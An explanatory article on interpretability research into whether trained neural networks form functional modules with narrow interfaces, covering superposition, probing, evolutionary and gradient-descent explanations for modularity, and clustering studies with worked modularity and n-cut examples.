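# Functional modules in neural networks and probing at the interfaces between them

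## Modules, interfaces and probes

A module in a neural network is a part that a researcher can describe separately from the rest. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples. Engineers design the training procedure, and the procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the finished network does, so nobody specifies a division of labour inside it, though training may produce one. Interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, investigates whether it does. If two parts of a network do different jobs and pass each other little information, the link between them is a promising place to find out what the network is computing, because whatever one part contributes to the other has to cross that link.

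Suppose a program steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. At every step it receives a picture of the maze and outputs a move (up, down, left or right). Its early part extracts the layout of the walls, their colour and the position of the cheese from the picture, and its late part chooses the move. Only two numbers pass from the early part to the late one. The maze-solving networks researchers have trained are much messier, but this toy version is enough to show why anyone would want to look at those two numbers, and what must be true of a network for looking there to be useful.

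### Activations, directions and superposition

A network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input, so it may differ from one maze picture to the next.

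A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 activations, which mark a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as three parts of neuron 12 to one part of neuron 407, and a weighted sum of the activations gives the point's distance along it. Several directions span a subspace, and two of them span a plane. The two numbers in the maze program could be the activations of two neurons, or just as well the positions along two directions that involve all 500.

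Neurons are awkward units of description because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A rotation can cause this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features (properties of the input that a network represents), each stored on its own neuron. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but no information is lost, because rotating them back restores the original arrangement.

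Superposition is a different and more troublesome cause, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are present at strength 1, a reading along either returns 1.31. Errors of this size are tolerable as long as few features are present at once.

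A linear decoder can score badly on a feature that a layer stores almost perfectly, even in the smallest case, where two features share one number. Suppose feature A adds 1 to the number, feature B subtracts 1, and each is present independently with probability p. Shi and colleagues show that a decoder that reads positive values as A and negative values as B is wrong only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². This decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance in each feature, or about 99% when p is 0.01. A linear decoder, which can only scale the number and add a constant, explains at most half, however rare the features are.

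*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested whether small networks could compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then recover it. With a slight nonlinearity, the networks could store more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that neurons with several meanings do not prove it, because such neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need. They also treat the underlying assumption, that features correspond to directions, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

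### Writers and readers in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer has an unusual internal layout. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token's position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as a plain encoding of the token, and every component that comes along adds its output to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after some number of layers is therefore a sum:

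stream = token encoding + attention output 1 + MLP output 1 + attention output 2 + MLP output 2 + …

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this view of the architecture, in which components read from and write to a shared stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It projects the stream at each position into a much smaller space, computes how much weight each position should give to the others, takes the corresponding weighted mixture and writes the result back. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. Each neuron's incoming weights are the direction it reads from the stream, and its outgoing weights are the direction it writes.

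Individual neurons inside an MLP are worth examining because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. No operation in the residual stream singles out one coordinate over another, so a search for meaningful quantities there has to consider every direction.

Addition also means that what an early layer wrote stays in the sum until a later component writes its negative. The residual stream as a whole is therefore a wide channel, and if a transformer has narrow links, they must be subspaces within it. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, provides at least one good candidate. It found that components write features into small subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose smallest version has a 768-dimensional stream.

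### Structural and functional modules

The word "module" has two meanings. A structural module is a group of units that connect more strongly to each other than to the rest of the network. Researchers can find one from the network's connections alone, and formal scores measure how cleanly a network splits into such groups. A functional module is a set of weights, neurons or directions whose removal impairs one ability but not others, so finding one requires an experiment.

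The usual experiment is ablation, in which researchers switch off a neuron, weight or direction by replacing its value with zero, an average, or its value on some other input, and see what the network can no longer do. A single such result is weak evidence. If ablating part A ruins navigation and leaves colour recognition intact, navigation may simply be the more fragile skill, which damage anywhere would impair. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing part A impairs task A but not task B and removing part B does the reverse.

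A network's structural modules need not match its functional ones, which are much harder to inspect. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two groups of 25 neurons and showed each group its own handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on recognising a digit and on whether the two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even), so in principle the groups had to exchange a single bit. The experimenters varied the fraction p of possible connections between the groups. For these networks, a standard score for structural modularity is (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), with a maximum of 0.5. Even at scores above 0.4, where p is below about one in nine, the groups specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose sharply only close to the maximum. This is a toy network, but Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025),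 in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found a compatible result using a training penalty that pushed networks to split into clusters with little interaction. The clustered networks used smaller circuits, meaning fewer components for a given behaviour, but showed no more task specialisation than before.

A network can also have functional modules that don't correspond to groups of neurons. If two modules occupy separate groups of neurons, and the space of activations is rotated so that each module spreads over every neuron, both modules still exist as subspaces, but no grouping of neurons matches them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found something close to this in recurrent networks (networks that process their input step by step) trained on laboratory tasks from psychology, such as responding in the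 direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with one kind of nonlinearity, ablating groups of neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. Ablating subspaces in the same networks gave 0.37 when the search for subspaces allowed only rotations, and 0.47 when it also allowed directions that are not perpendicular. With a different nonlinearity, ablating groups of neurons gave 0.59. So whether modules show up in groups of neurons or only in subspaces depends on details of the network, such as its nonlinearity, that have little to do with the tasks.

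Modules can also be sets of individual weights rather than whole neurons. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) froze a trained network and learned, for each task, which weights to keep and which to delete. Two such modules can share neurons but use different connections.

### Interfaces and their width

An interface is whatever carries information from one module to another. The component that puts a signal on it is the writer, and the component that takes it off is the reader. An interface is narrow if it has far fewer dimensions, or carries far less information, than the modules it joins. It can be very narrow by one of these measures but not by the other.

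An interface's dimensions are the independent numbers that cross it, and the maze program's interface has two. How much information they carry depends on how finely the reader can distinguish their values. If each number lies between −1 and 1 and the reader distinguishes steps of 0.01, each has 201 possible values, the pair has 40,401, and the interface can carry a little over 15 bits. If the reader distinguishes only −1, 0 and 1, the pair has nine values and can carry about 3 bits, still more than the 2 bits needed to pick one of four moves. With unlimited precision, the pair could carry any amount of information. Shi and colleagues note that a finite number of dimensions therefore sets no limit until someone specifies the precision. An interface can also have many coordinates but carry little information, as when five hundred numbers all repeat the same yes or no and together carry one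 bit.

Spare capacity allows leakage, which is information that passes through an interface inside variables labelled as something else. For example, if a researcher has labelled the two numbers "direction of the path to the cheese", the third decimal place of the first number could still track the colour of the walls.

### Why probe at an interface

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. To probe the maze program for wall colour, a researcher would run it on a few thousand mazes, record the activations at one point in the network, and label each maze with the colour of its walls. They would then fit a linear classifier on most of the mazes and test it on the rest. If the classifier predicts well on the test mazes, wall colour is decodable at that point.

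Decoding information from a representation shows that the representation holds it, but not that later computation uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and cite cases where the information held differs from the information used. Language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. In human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from broad stretches of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

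Probing the early part of the maze program can easily mislead. A probe there can read the colour of the walls, since the early part extracts it, but this doesn't show how the program chooses its moves. The same probe applied to the two numbers at the interface should fail, unless colour is passed on too, while a probe for the direction of the path should succeed. Moving the probe to the interface excludes whatever the early part computes but doesn't pass on, so the probe can decode only information that the chooser receives.

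The chooser might receive that third decimal place but not use it, though. The only way to find out is to change the numbers and see whether the move changes. Correlations in the mazes can also mislead a probe. If mazes with red walls tend to have their cheese in the top right corner, the probe will predict the colour from the direction of the path, even though the network doesn't send colour across the interface. The researcher needs test mazes in which wall colour and cheese position vary independently.

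All of this assumes that the parts exist, that the link between them is narrow, and that we can name what it carries. These assumptions are true of the maze program by stipulation, but any of them can be false for a trained network.

If the parts do not exist as described, the two numbers may be only one of several routes by which information reaches the chooser. If the chooser can also access the picture directly, a probe on the two numbers will miss any information that arrives that way. Such side routes form easily in a transformer, because anything an early component writes to the residual stream remains available to every later component.

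If the link is wide, moving the probe there gains nothing, because wall colour will be decodable on the link as well. In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, johnswentworth (2023) gives one reason to hope for narrow links. He suggests that a network with random initial weights passes on almost no information, so a channel from one end to the other forms only if training adjusts every part along the way, and training will build no more of it than the task requires. The post presents the starting point as a plausible hypothesis without defending it. Erik Jenner objected in the comments that a random network with equally wide layers and an invertible nonlinearity is invertible, and so loses no information. Jenner argued that a random network instead scrambles information into a form that later parts cannot easily use, and johnswentworth largely agreed. The argument may still hold after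 that correction, but it then needs a measure of usable information, which is harder to define than a count of bits.

Identifying what a link carries is a separate difficulty, which remains even when the link is narrow. Researchers have to choose which quantity to look for before they train a probe, and Barez and colleagues stress that the concepts a network uses need not match any category that people have a word for. The two numbers might encode some mixture of the cheese's position and the path's direction that happened to suit the chooser. Probes for position and direction would then both score fairly well, even though neither label would be correct.

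## Theoretical reasons to expect modules and shared formats

Training rewards a network for correct outputs, and a network without modules can produce the same outputs as a modular one. If modules form anyway, something other than correct outputs must favour them.

Biologists were the first to ask why modules evolve. Animals have separate organs, such as the heart and the liver, yet networks that evolve in computer simulations are usually non-modular. Such a simulation scores a population of random networks on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* attributes the lack of modules to non-modular solutions being far more common than modular ones and usually performing better. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because at least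 one of the many possible new connections between them almost always improves the score.

### Goals that vary in parts

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that a changing environment can produce modules. They evolved networks to recognize objects on an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns in the left (L) and right (R) halves counted as objects. Under the goal "L and R", the network had to output yes only if both halves contained an object. Under "L or R", one object was enough. Networks that evolved under "L and R" alone did not separate into modules. When Kashtan and Alon repeatedly switched between the two goals, the networks developed one module for each half and a small final part that combined their outputs. Only this final part had to change when the goal switched. Such goals are called "modularly varying", meaning that they combine the same subproblems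 in different ways.

*Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) presents an attempt by a team from AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, to explain why this should work. When the goal changes, a tangled network may have to adjust almost all of its parameters (the numbers that training or evolution sets), because each of them affects everything the network does. A modular network has to adjust only the part that combines the answers. If that part holds a tenth of the parameters, the search for a new solution has a tenth as many dimensions. The team guessed that the time gradient descent needs near an optimum is proportional to something between the square root of the number of dimensions and the number itself. If so, the modular network would adapt three to ten times faster.

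Even defining a modular change of goal was difficult. The team counted a change as modular if there were two networks, one for each goal, that differed only within a single module. A commenter objected that a network often needs only a tenth of its parameters to solve a task. Two networks could then share the unused nine tenths and differ only in the rest, so every change of goal would count as modular.

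The argument has a bigger gap, which is that it compares a modular network with a typical tangled one, and selection may find an atypical one. The team noticed this only after failing to reproduce the 2005 result. They repeated the neural-network experiment with a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduce, but did not repeat a second experiment on logic circuits. Across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules, the networks were just as tangled under switching goals as under a fixed one.

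CallumMcDougall's team suspected that repeatedly switching between the same two goals selects for networks that are good at that one switch. One of the many non-modular solutions may get from "and" to "or" with even fewer changes than a modular network needs, and a long run of identical switches gives evolution time to find it. If so, goals that keep the same subproblems but never repeat should produce modules after all. The team also acknowledged that its version of the experiment might be unable to find modular solutions under any conditions.

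Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, did get modular networks by switching goals on the same retina task, though the effect weakened when the goals switched too rarely. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. The effect seems real in some set-ups, but it depends too much on the set-up to support a general prediction that trained networks will have modules.

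### A price on connections

In their main experiment, Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed at "L and R" for 25,000 generations instead of switching it. They compared two kinds of selection, with 50 runs of each. One selected for performance alone. The other also favoured short connections, measured by the sum of their squared lengths, but applied this criterion only a quarter of the time.

| Result | Performance alone | Performance and wiring cost |
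|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "L and R" to "L or R" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "L or R" to "L and R" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score Q compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. Clune and colleagues searched for good networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect ones throughout, including many with high cost and low modularity. Selection for performance alone therefore would not favor modules. Among the lowest-cost perfect networks, however, lower cost went with higher modularity. Modules and fast adaptation were both by-products of reducing connection cost. Measuring cost by the number of connections instead of their length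 gave similar results.

Penalizing connections also raised Q, by a smaller amount, when the task was to report whether any four pixels were on, which does not divide into a left and a right problem. A network's structural modules may therefore result from the penalty and be weak evidence of how the task divides.

These networks were also tiny, with at most 23 nodes including the inputs and the output, and they evolved by random mutation. Nearly all current networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the error depends on each weight and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

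### What gradient descent favours

Plain gradient descent does not penalise connections or active neurons. In brains, neural activity uses energy, which might explain their specialised regions even if specialisation does not improve performance. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that artificial networks face no such pressure, so modules in them would be evidence that the task alone can produce specialisation. One example it cites is simple recurrent networks that, after training on many tasks, had groups of neurons engaged in only one task each.

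Engineers often add a penalty called weight decay, which in effect penalises the sum of the squared weights. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, show why this doesn't favour modules. Suppose two signals each travel along their own connection with a weight of 1, so the squares add up to 2. Rotating the signals by 45 degrees sends both of them through both neurons, along four connections with weights of about 0.71 in size. Those squares also add up to 2, so weight decay penalises separate and mixed channels equally. A penalty on the absolute sizes would be 2 for the separate channels and 2.83 for the mixed ones. This fits the finding of Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, that a penalty on absolute sizes produced compact subnetworks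 for particular tasks, while a penalty on squares had much less effect.

Qian and colleagues looked for a pressure that would separate the channels, and found one in noise that grows with a neuron's activity, as it does in biological neurons. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. Without noise, or with noise of constant size, the solutions were tangled. A network can mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later, and there are many more ways to do that than to keep them apart. When the noise grew with activity, four separate channels formed. For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected error of

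extra error = σ² × sum of (outgoing weight)² × |activity|^α

where σ is the strength of the noise, the sum runs over all outgoing connections of the hidden neurons, and α sets how the noise grows. With α = 0 the noise has constant size and the formula reduces to weight decay. With α = 1 or 2, a connection costs more if the neuron behind it is very active. Penalising this product directly, without any noise, also produced modules. There are limits, though. The noise did not produce modules in a linear network, and the amount of training data required grows exponentially with the number of separate functions.

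The data can also determine whether modules form. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose activations cannot be negative and are penalised by their squares. Suppose two uncorrelated quantities each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A neuron that encodes their sum needs a constant added to keep it from going negative. If both quantities can reach −1 on the same input, that constant must be 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the penalty. Two separate neurons need a constant of 1 each, which adds 2 in total. But if the two quantities are never very low together, so that their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's constant adds only 1.44, and mixing gives the smaller penalty.

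For a linear network that has to reproduce its input, Dorrell and colleagues turned this into an exact condition. The condition depends on which extreme combinations occur in the data, and in one example removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones. Nonlinear networks followed the same trend. When a network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it lay, the two answers occupied separate neurons only if training penalised activity, which ordinary training does not usually do.

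Switching goals can also produce modules under gradient descent, under conditions that Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, worked out. Their simplest model has two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and two adjustable gates, c₁ and c₂:

output = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

Consider a network with two weight matrices, each with its own gate, that learns two tasks alternating in long blocks, with no signal for which task is current. If the gates learn faster than the weights, stay positive and add up to about 1, each matrix specialises in one task. After that, mainly the gates change when the task changes. A nearly closed gate protects its matrix from being overwritten, and a specialised matrix makes its gate respond faster. Without these constraints, both matrices relearn the current task in every block. Specialisation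 also increased with block length. Ordinary training shuffles its examples, so it has no such blocks.

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect modules even when training adds no penalty and doesn't change the order of the data. Lucius Bushnaq had been on the AI Safety Camp team, which suspected that modular solutions might be broader than tangled ones. A solution is broad if many nearby settings of the parameters work equally well. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models with redundant parameters, predicts a bias towards such solutions. Every way of changing the parameters without changing what the network computes makes a solution broader. In separate modules these freedoms add up, because using one doesn't restrict the others. In a tangled network they can interfere.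 For example, if the error is w₁²w₂² and both parameters start at zero, changing either one alone leaves the error at zero but changing both raises it, so the perfect solutions form a cross instead of filling a plane.

This argument favours narrow interfaces as well as modules. Each variable that one module passes to another restricts the changes guaranteed not to disturb the other module, so a link with fewer variables leaves both modules freer to change. But the argument is heuristic, and Bushnaq and colleagues state its limits. It compares networks that are otherwise equal, and leaves out the freedom to vary the connections between modules. It could also fail if tangled solutions greatly outnumber modular ones, as they did in simulated evolution.

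*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite, that gradient descent tends to fracture functions into redundant pieces and entangle them with pieces of other functions, so that behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. Both views are hypotheses, and neither has a proof that covers large networks trained in the usual way.

### Messages with stable meanings

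Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2022 that if modules form, they should exchange information in a consistent format, and that decoding this format would explain far more than studying one feature at a time.

Ruthenis imagines a customer who can supply various resources and an artist who can make various sculptures. To get a particular sculpture, the customer has to send a message specifying it, and the artist has to reply with a message specifying the resources needed. If there are only a few possible sculptures, the two can number them, provided that "1" always means the same sculpture. Numbering is impractical when there are many, but sculptures have parts, so the customer can instead state the number of figures, the expression on the first figure, its height, and so on. If each of five figures can have any of ten expressions and ten heights, there are ten billion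 possible sculptures, but a message with ten slots can specify any of them. These slots are the message's format, and someone who works out what they mean can read every message, including ones never sent before.

On this view, two modules in a network would face the same problem and arrive at a similar solution. Ruthenis compares the researcher's task to reading programs in an unfamiliar programming language, where most of the effort goes into learning the language and each further program is then easy. Without a shared format, the task would be like reading randomly generated machine code in which every program works differently. A shared format should also make edits more predictable, because a channel that exists to carry messages should have few side effects. A commenter on the post suggested that formats may spread because, once two modules communicate, it is probably easier for a third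 to adopt their format than to establish another.

The weak step in this argument is from stable meanings to a format made of slots. A trained network's weights are fixed, so the same activations always have the same effect on the module that reads them, even if the code is messy. The modules that write and read the code are trained together, so they can use any code that works. Slots become useful when the network has to handle combinations it did not meet in training, because a reader that has learned each slot separately then has an advantage over one that has memorised whole messages.

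Ruthenis applied the argument to a hypothetical advanced agent whose main parts are a world model (a store of concepts and facts), a planner, and many learned heuristics, each triggered by particular circumstances. The world model would have to supply information to both the heuristics and the planner. The heuristics would sometimes call for incompatible actions, so they would need a common mechanism for settling conflicts, which would feed into the planner. The planner would write new concepts into the world model and read its own earlier plans. Ruthenis also counted the world model as an interface, since it stands between the world and the rest of the agent.

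Even on Ruthenis's account, the link between the world model and the heuristics lacks a shared format. Each heuristic would probably learn to read the world model in its own way, through a separate interface. The heuristics' inner workings would also have no common structure, so researchers would have to decode them one by one.

A second difficulty is that the argument assumes compressed messages, but gradient descent does not penalize wide links. A transformer's residual stream is one such link, so the transformer's components do not need to compress what they pass on. If Bushnaq and colleagues are right, training tends to produce narrow links anyway, but the tendency may be weak.

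### A shared world model and natural abstractions

In a follow-up post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues for concentrating on the world model, and for expecting one shared model instead of many small ones. An AI that plays chess and argues with people could keep separate models for the two activities as long as neither affects the other. But if it plays against the person it is arguing with, a heated argument may affect the opponent's next move, and a lost game may affect how the opponent takes the next point, so the AI has to combine what it knows about both. A planner is another reason to expect a shared model, because any fact might matter to a plan. The link from the world model to the planner would then have to be able to carry any concept, even if it carried only a few at a time.

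The evidence Ruthenis cites does not fit this picture well. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower reflected the change, but its answers about Rome did not mention the tower. Similarly, an edit to a fact about cheese did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese. Ruthenis suspects partly that the models had a unified world model that researchers had not found, and partly that one forms only in more capable systems. Either may be true, but both explanations make the prediction hard to refute with the models available at the time.

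Modules could share a format that people can't read. Ruthenis hopes it will be readable, based on the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the idea that the world largely determines which concepts are efficient, so different learning systems, including people, converge on the same ones. Distant parts of the world affect each other mostly through a small amount of summary information, and a good concept captures such a summary. CallumMcDougall's team saw this as a reason to expect modules too. Temperature and terrain can change independently, so it helps an animal to handle them with separate systems that can also change independently.

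The hypothesis is about concepts, however, and does not specify how a network encodes them. Two maze-solving networks could both have the concept of a path to the cheese but represent it along unrelated directions. A network might also rely on concepts that people lack, so anyone who had decoded its format would still have to translate the content.

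## Grouping neurons by connections and activity

Theory doesn't settle whether ordinary training produces modules, so researchers have also looked for them in existing networks. They usually use clustering algorithms, which group neurons by some measure, such as how strongly they are connected or whether they are active at the same time. These algorithms return groups even when the input is noise, so the results need both a control, such as the same network with its weights shuffled, and a causal check, such as ablation.

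### The modularity score Q

To cluster a network by its connections, researchers turn it into a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each neuron becomes a node, and each weight becomes an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. The most common score for a division of a graph into groups is the modularity score Q, the one that Clune and colleagues reported for their evolved networks. Every edge has two ends, and

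Q = sum over groups of [share of edges inside the group − (share of edge ends in the group)²]

The squared term is the share of edges that would fall inside the group if all the edge ends were paired at random.

Take two triangles joined by a single edge. This graph has 7 edges and 14 edge ends. Each triangle contains 3 edges and 7 edge ends, so dividing the graph into its two triangles gives

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 6/7 − 1/2 = 5/14 ≈ 0.36

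Putting all six nodes into one group gives 1 − 1 = 0. In practice nobody knows the right division beforehand, so an algorithm searches for the one with the highest Q. Even a random graph usually gets a positive score this way, because the search picks the best of a huge number of divisions.

Most clustering methods expect the members of a group to connect to each other, but neurons in the same layer of a neural network have no direct connections. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) instead grouped neurons in the same layer that had similar incoming and outgoing connections. When the data consisted of several independent parts, this method divided the trained network into separate smaller networks. Clusters can also span several layers, so that neurons can connect to other members of their cluster in the next layer.

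### Normalised cut and shuffled weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, took this second route and used a different score, the normalised cut or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over groups of (weight of edges leaving the group ÷ weight of all edge ends in the group)

Each triangle in the example has one edge leaving it and seven edge ends, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group, which is 1/7, or about 14%, here.

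Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is infeasible for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues approximated it with spectral clustering. This method uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of connection strengths to give each neuron coordinates, so that strongly connected neurons get similar coordinates. It then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together, in this case into 12 clusters. As a control, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the weights, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut, that arrangement must be responsible.

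The table shows their n-cuts converted to the share of weight that leaves a cluster. Pruning here means deleting connections late in training until 90% are gone, and dropout means switching off random neurons at each training step. The fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In the convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, each node represents one filter's output.

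| Network and training | Weight leaving a cluster | Same, after shuffling | Networks more clustered than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits, no pruning | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, pruning | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, pruning and dropout | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, pruning and a penalty on absolute weights | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
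| Small convolutional, digits, pruning and dropout | 86% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, small photographs, dropout | 74% | 69% | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, small photographs, pruning and dropout | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |

Some networks are reliably more clustered than chance, but not by much. In every trained network in the table, more than half of a typical cluster's connection weight goes to neurons outside it, so the interfaces between clusters are too wide to be bottlenecks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the first version of this work, called its networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It used four clusters and 320 shuffles. On small photographs without dropout, only one of ten fully connected networks was more clustered than all its shuffles, and five were less clustered than all of them.

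Large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were each more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. The differences were again small. In VGG-16, 65% of the weight left a cluster, compared with 68% after shuffling. In ResNet-50, 34.4% did, compared with 34.9%. The ResNet-50 difference is statistically clear only because the network's shuffled versions hardly vary.

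In theory, a penalty on absolute weights should favour separate channels, but networks with this penalty were less clustered than those without it. This may be because digit recognition has no separate signals to keep apart.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this by training networks on images of two digits side by side. Some networks had to report the last digit of the sum, so they could process each half separately. Others had to name a single digit that appeared in both halves. After pruning, the networks trained on sums were more clustered than their shuffled versions by 6 percentage points, compared with only 1 point for those trained to name the repeated digit.

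Clusters also form when a task has no parts. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, which a network can only memorise. Without dropout, all ten pruned networks were more clustered than all their shuffles, by about 3 percentage points, a slightly larger gap than for networks trained on real digits without dropout. When there were too many random images to memorise, the networks were no more clustered than their shuffles. Clustering in the weights therefore accompanies learning, but it is poor evidence that the network has divided a task into parts.

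### When a cluster of weights is not a functional module

A graph of absolute weights can show a strong link where no information passes. Suppose neurons B and C each receive only the output of neuron A, with equal weights, and send their outputs to neuron D with weights 5 and −5. If B and C are otherwise identical, their contributions to D always cancel, so A has no influence on D by this route. The graph shows the four neurons as tightly connected because it leaves out the signs.

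The graph can also change while the function stays the same. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant term by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, doesn't change what the network computes. If the neuron starts with one incoming edge of strength 1 from its own group and one outgoing edge of strength 1 to another group, half of its connection weight leaves the group. After rescaling, the strengths are 10 and 0.1, and only about 1% leaves. Filan and colleagues fixed the scale of each neuron when they trained networks to form clusters, because training could otherwise have lowered the n-cut by rescaling alone.

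Removing the clusters is a more direct test. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues clustered the neurons of image classifiers either by weights or by correlations between activations. They split each cluster by layer, removed the pieces one at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Unusually important pieces were more common than chance would predict, but the typical piece was not reliably more important than a random group. On a scale where 1 means equal importance, the averages ranged from 0.68 to 1.21, depending on the network and the clustering method.

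A functional module should also matter much more for some abilities than for others. Hod and colleagues compared the damage across the classes of object that a network could recognise. They found that removing a cluster's piece hurt the classes more evenly, on average, than removing a random group did. The pieces may instead specialise in visual features that many classes share. In support of this, Hod and colleagues could usually generate an image that excited a whole piece more strongly than similar images excited random groups. Clustering by weights and by activity gave similar results on all these tests.

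### Similar causes and similar effects

Grouping neurons by activity avoids the problem of rescaled weights if the similarity measure ignores scale, as correlation does. Researchers must also define similarity, and *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. Neurons are similar upstream if the same inputs drive them, and similar downstream if they affect the output in the same way.

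Two neurons can easily be similar upstream but different downstream, or the reverse. For example, both might respond to a loop in the upper half of a digit, but one raises the score for "9" while the other lowers the score for "1". In the reverse case, two neurons detect unrelated strokes but both raise the score for "8".

Lange and colleagues measured the upstream similarity of two neurons by how much their activations vary together across images, and by whether both are sensitive to the same pixels. They measured downstream similarity by whether the two neurons have similar effects on the output layer, and by how much one neuron's effect on the error depends on the other's activation. Using these similarities in place of connection strengths, they then searched for the way of dividing each layer into groups that gave the highest Q. They studied 249 networks trained on handwritten digits,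 each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and used 500 untrained networks as a reference.

The upstream measures grouped neurons in largely the same way as each other, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groupings had little in common. This difference was also present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. Neurons that look like a single writer at an interface because they respond to the same thing may therefore not act as one for the parts of the network that read them.

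Dropout raised Q more than any other change to the training. Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower Q, since dropout should spread a function over many neurons. The number of clusters barely changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that the same redundancy may explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clustered. If so, a high score partly measures redundancy, which has little to do with a division of labour.

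### Looking for modules in language models

A fixed graph of weights is a poor fit for transformers because the strength of an attention link between two tokens depends on the text, and the number of links depends on the text's length. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 project supervised by John Wentworth, gave these reasons for studying activations instead. It also looked for a narrow point that all information must pass through, but could not search the whole model at once because of the residual stream.

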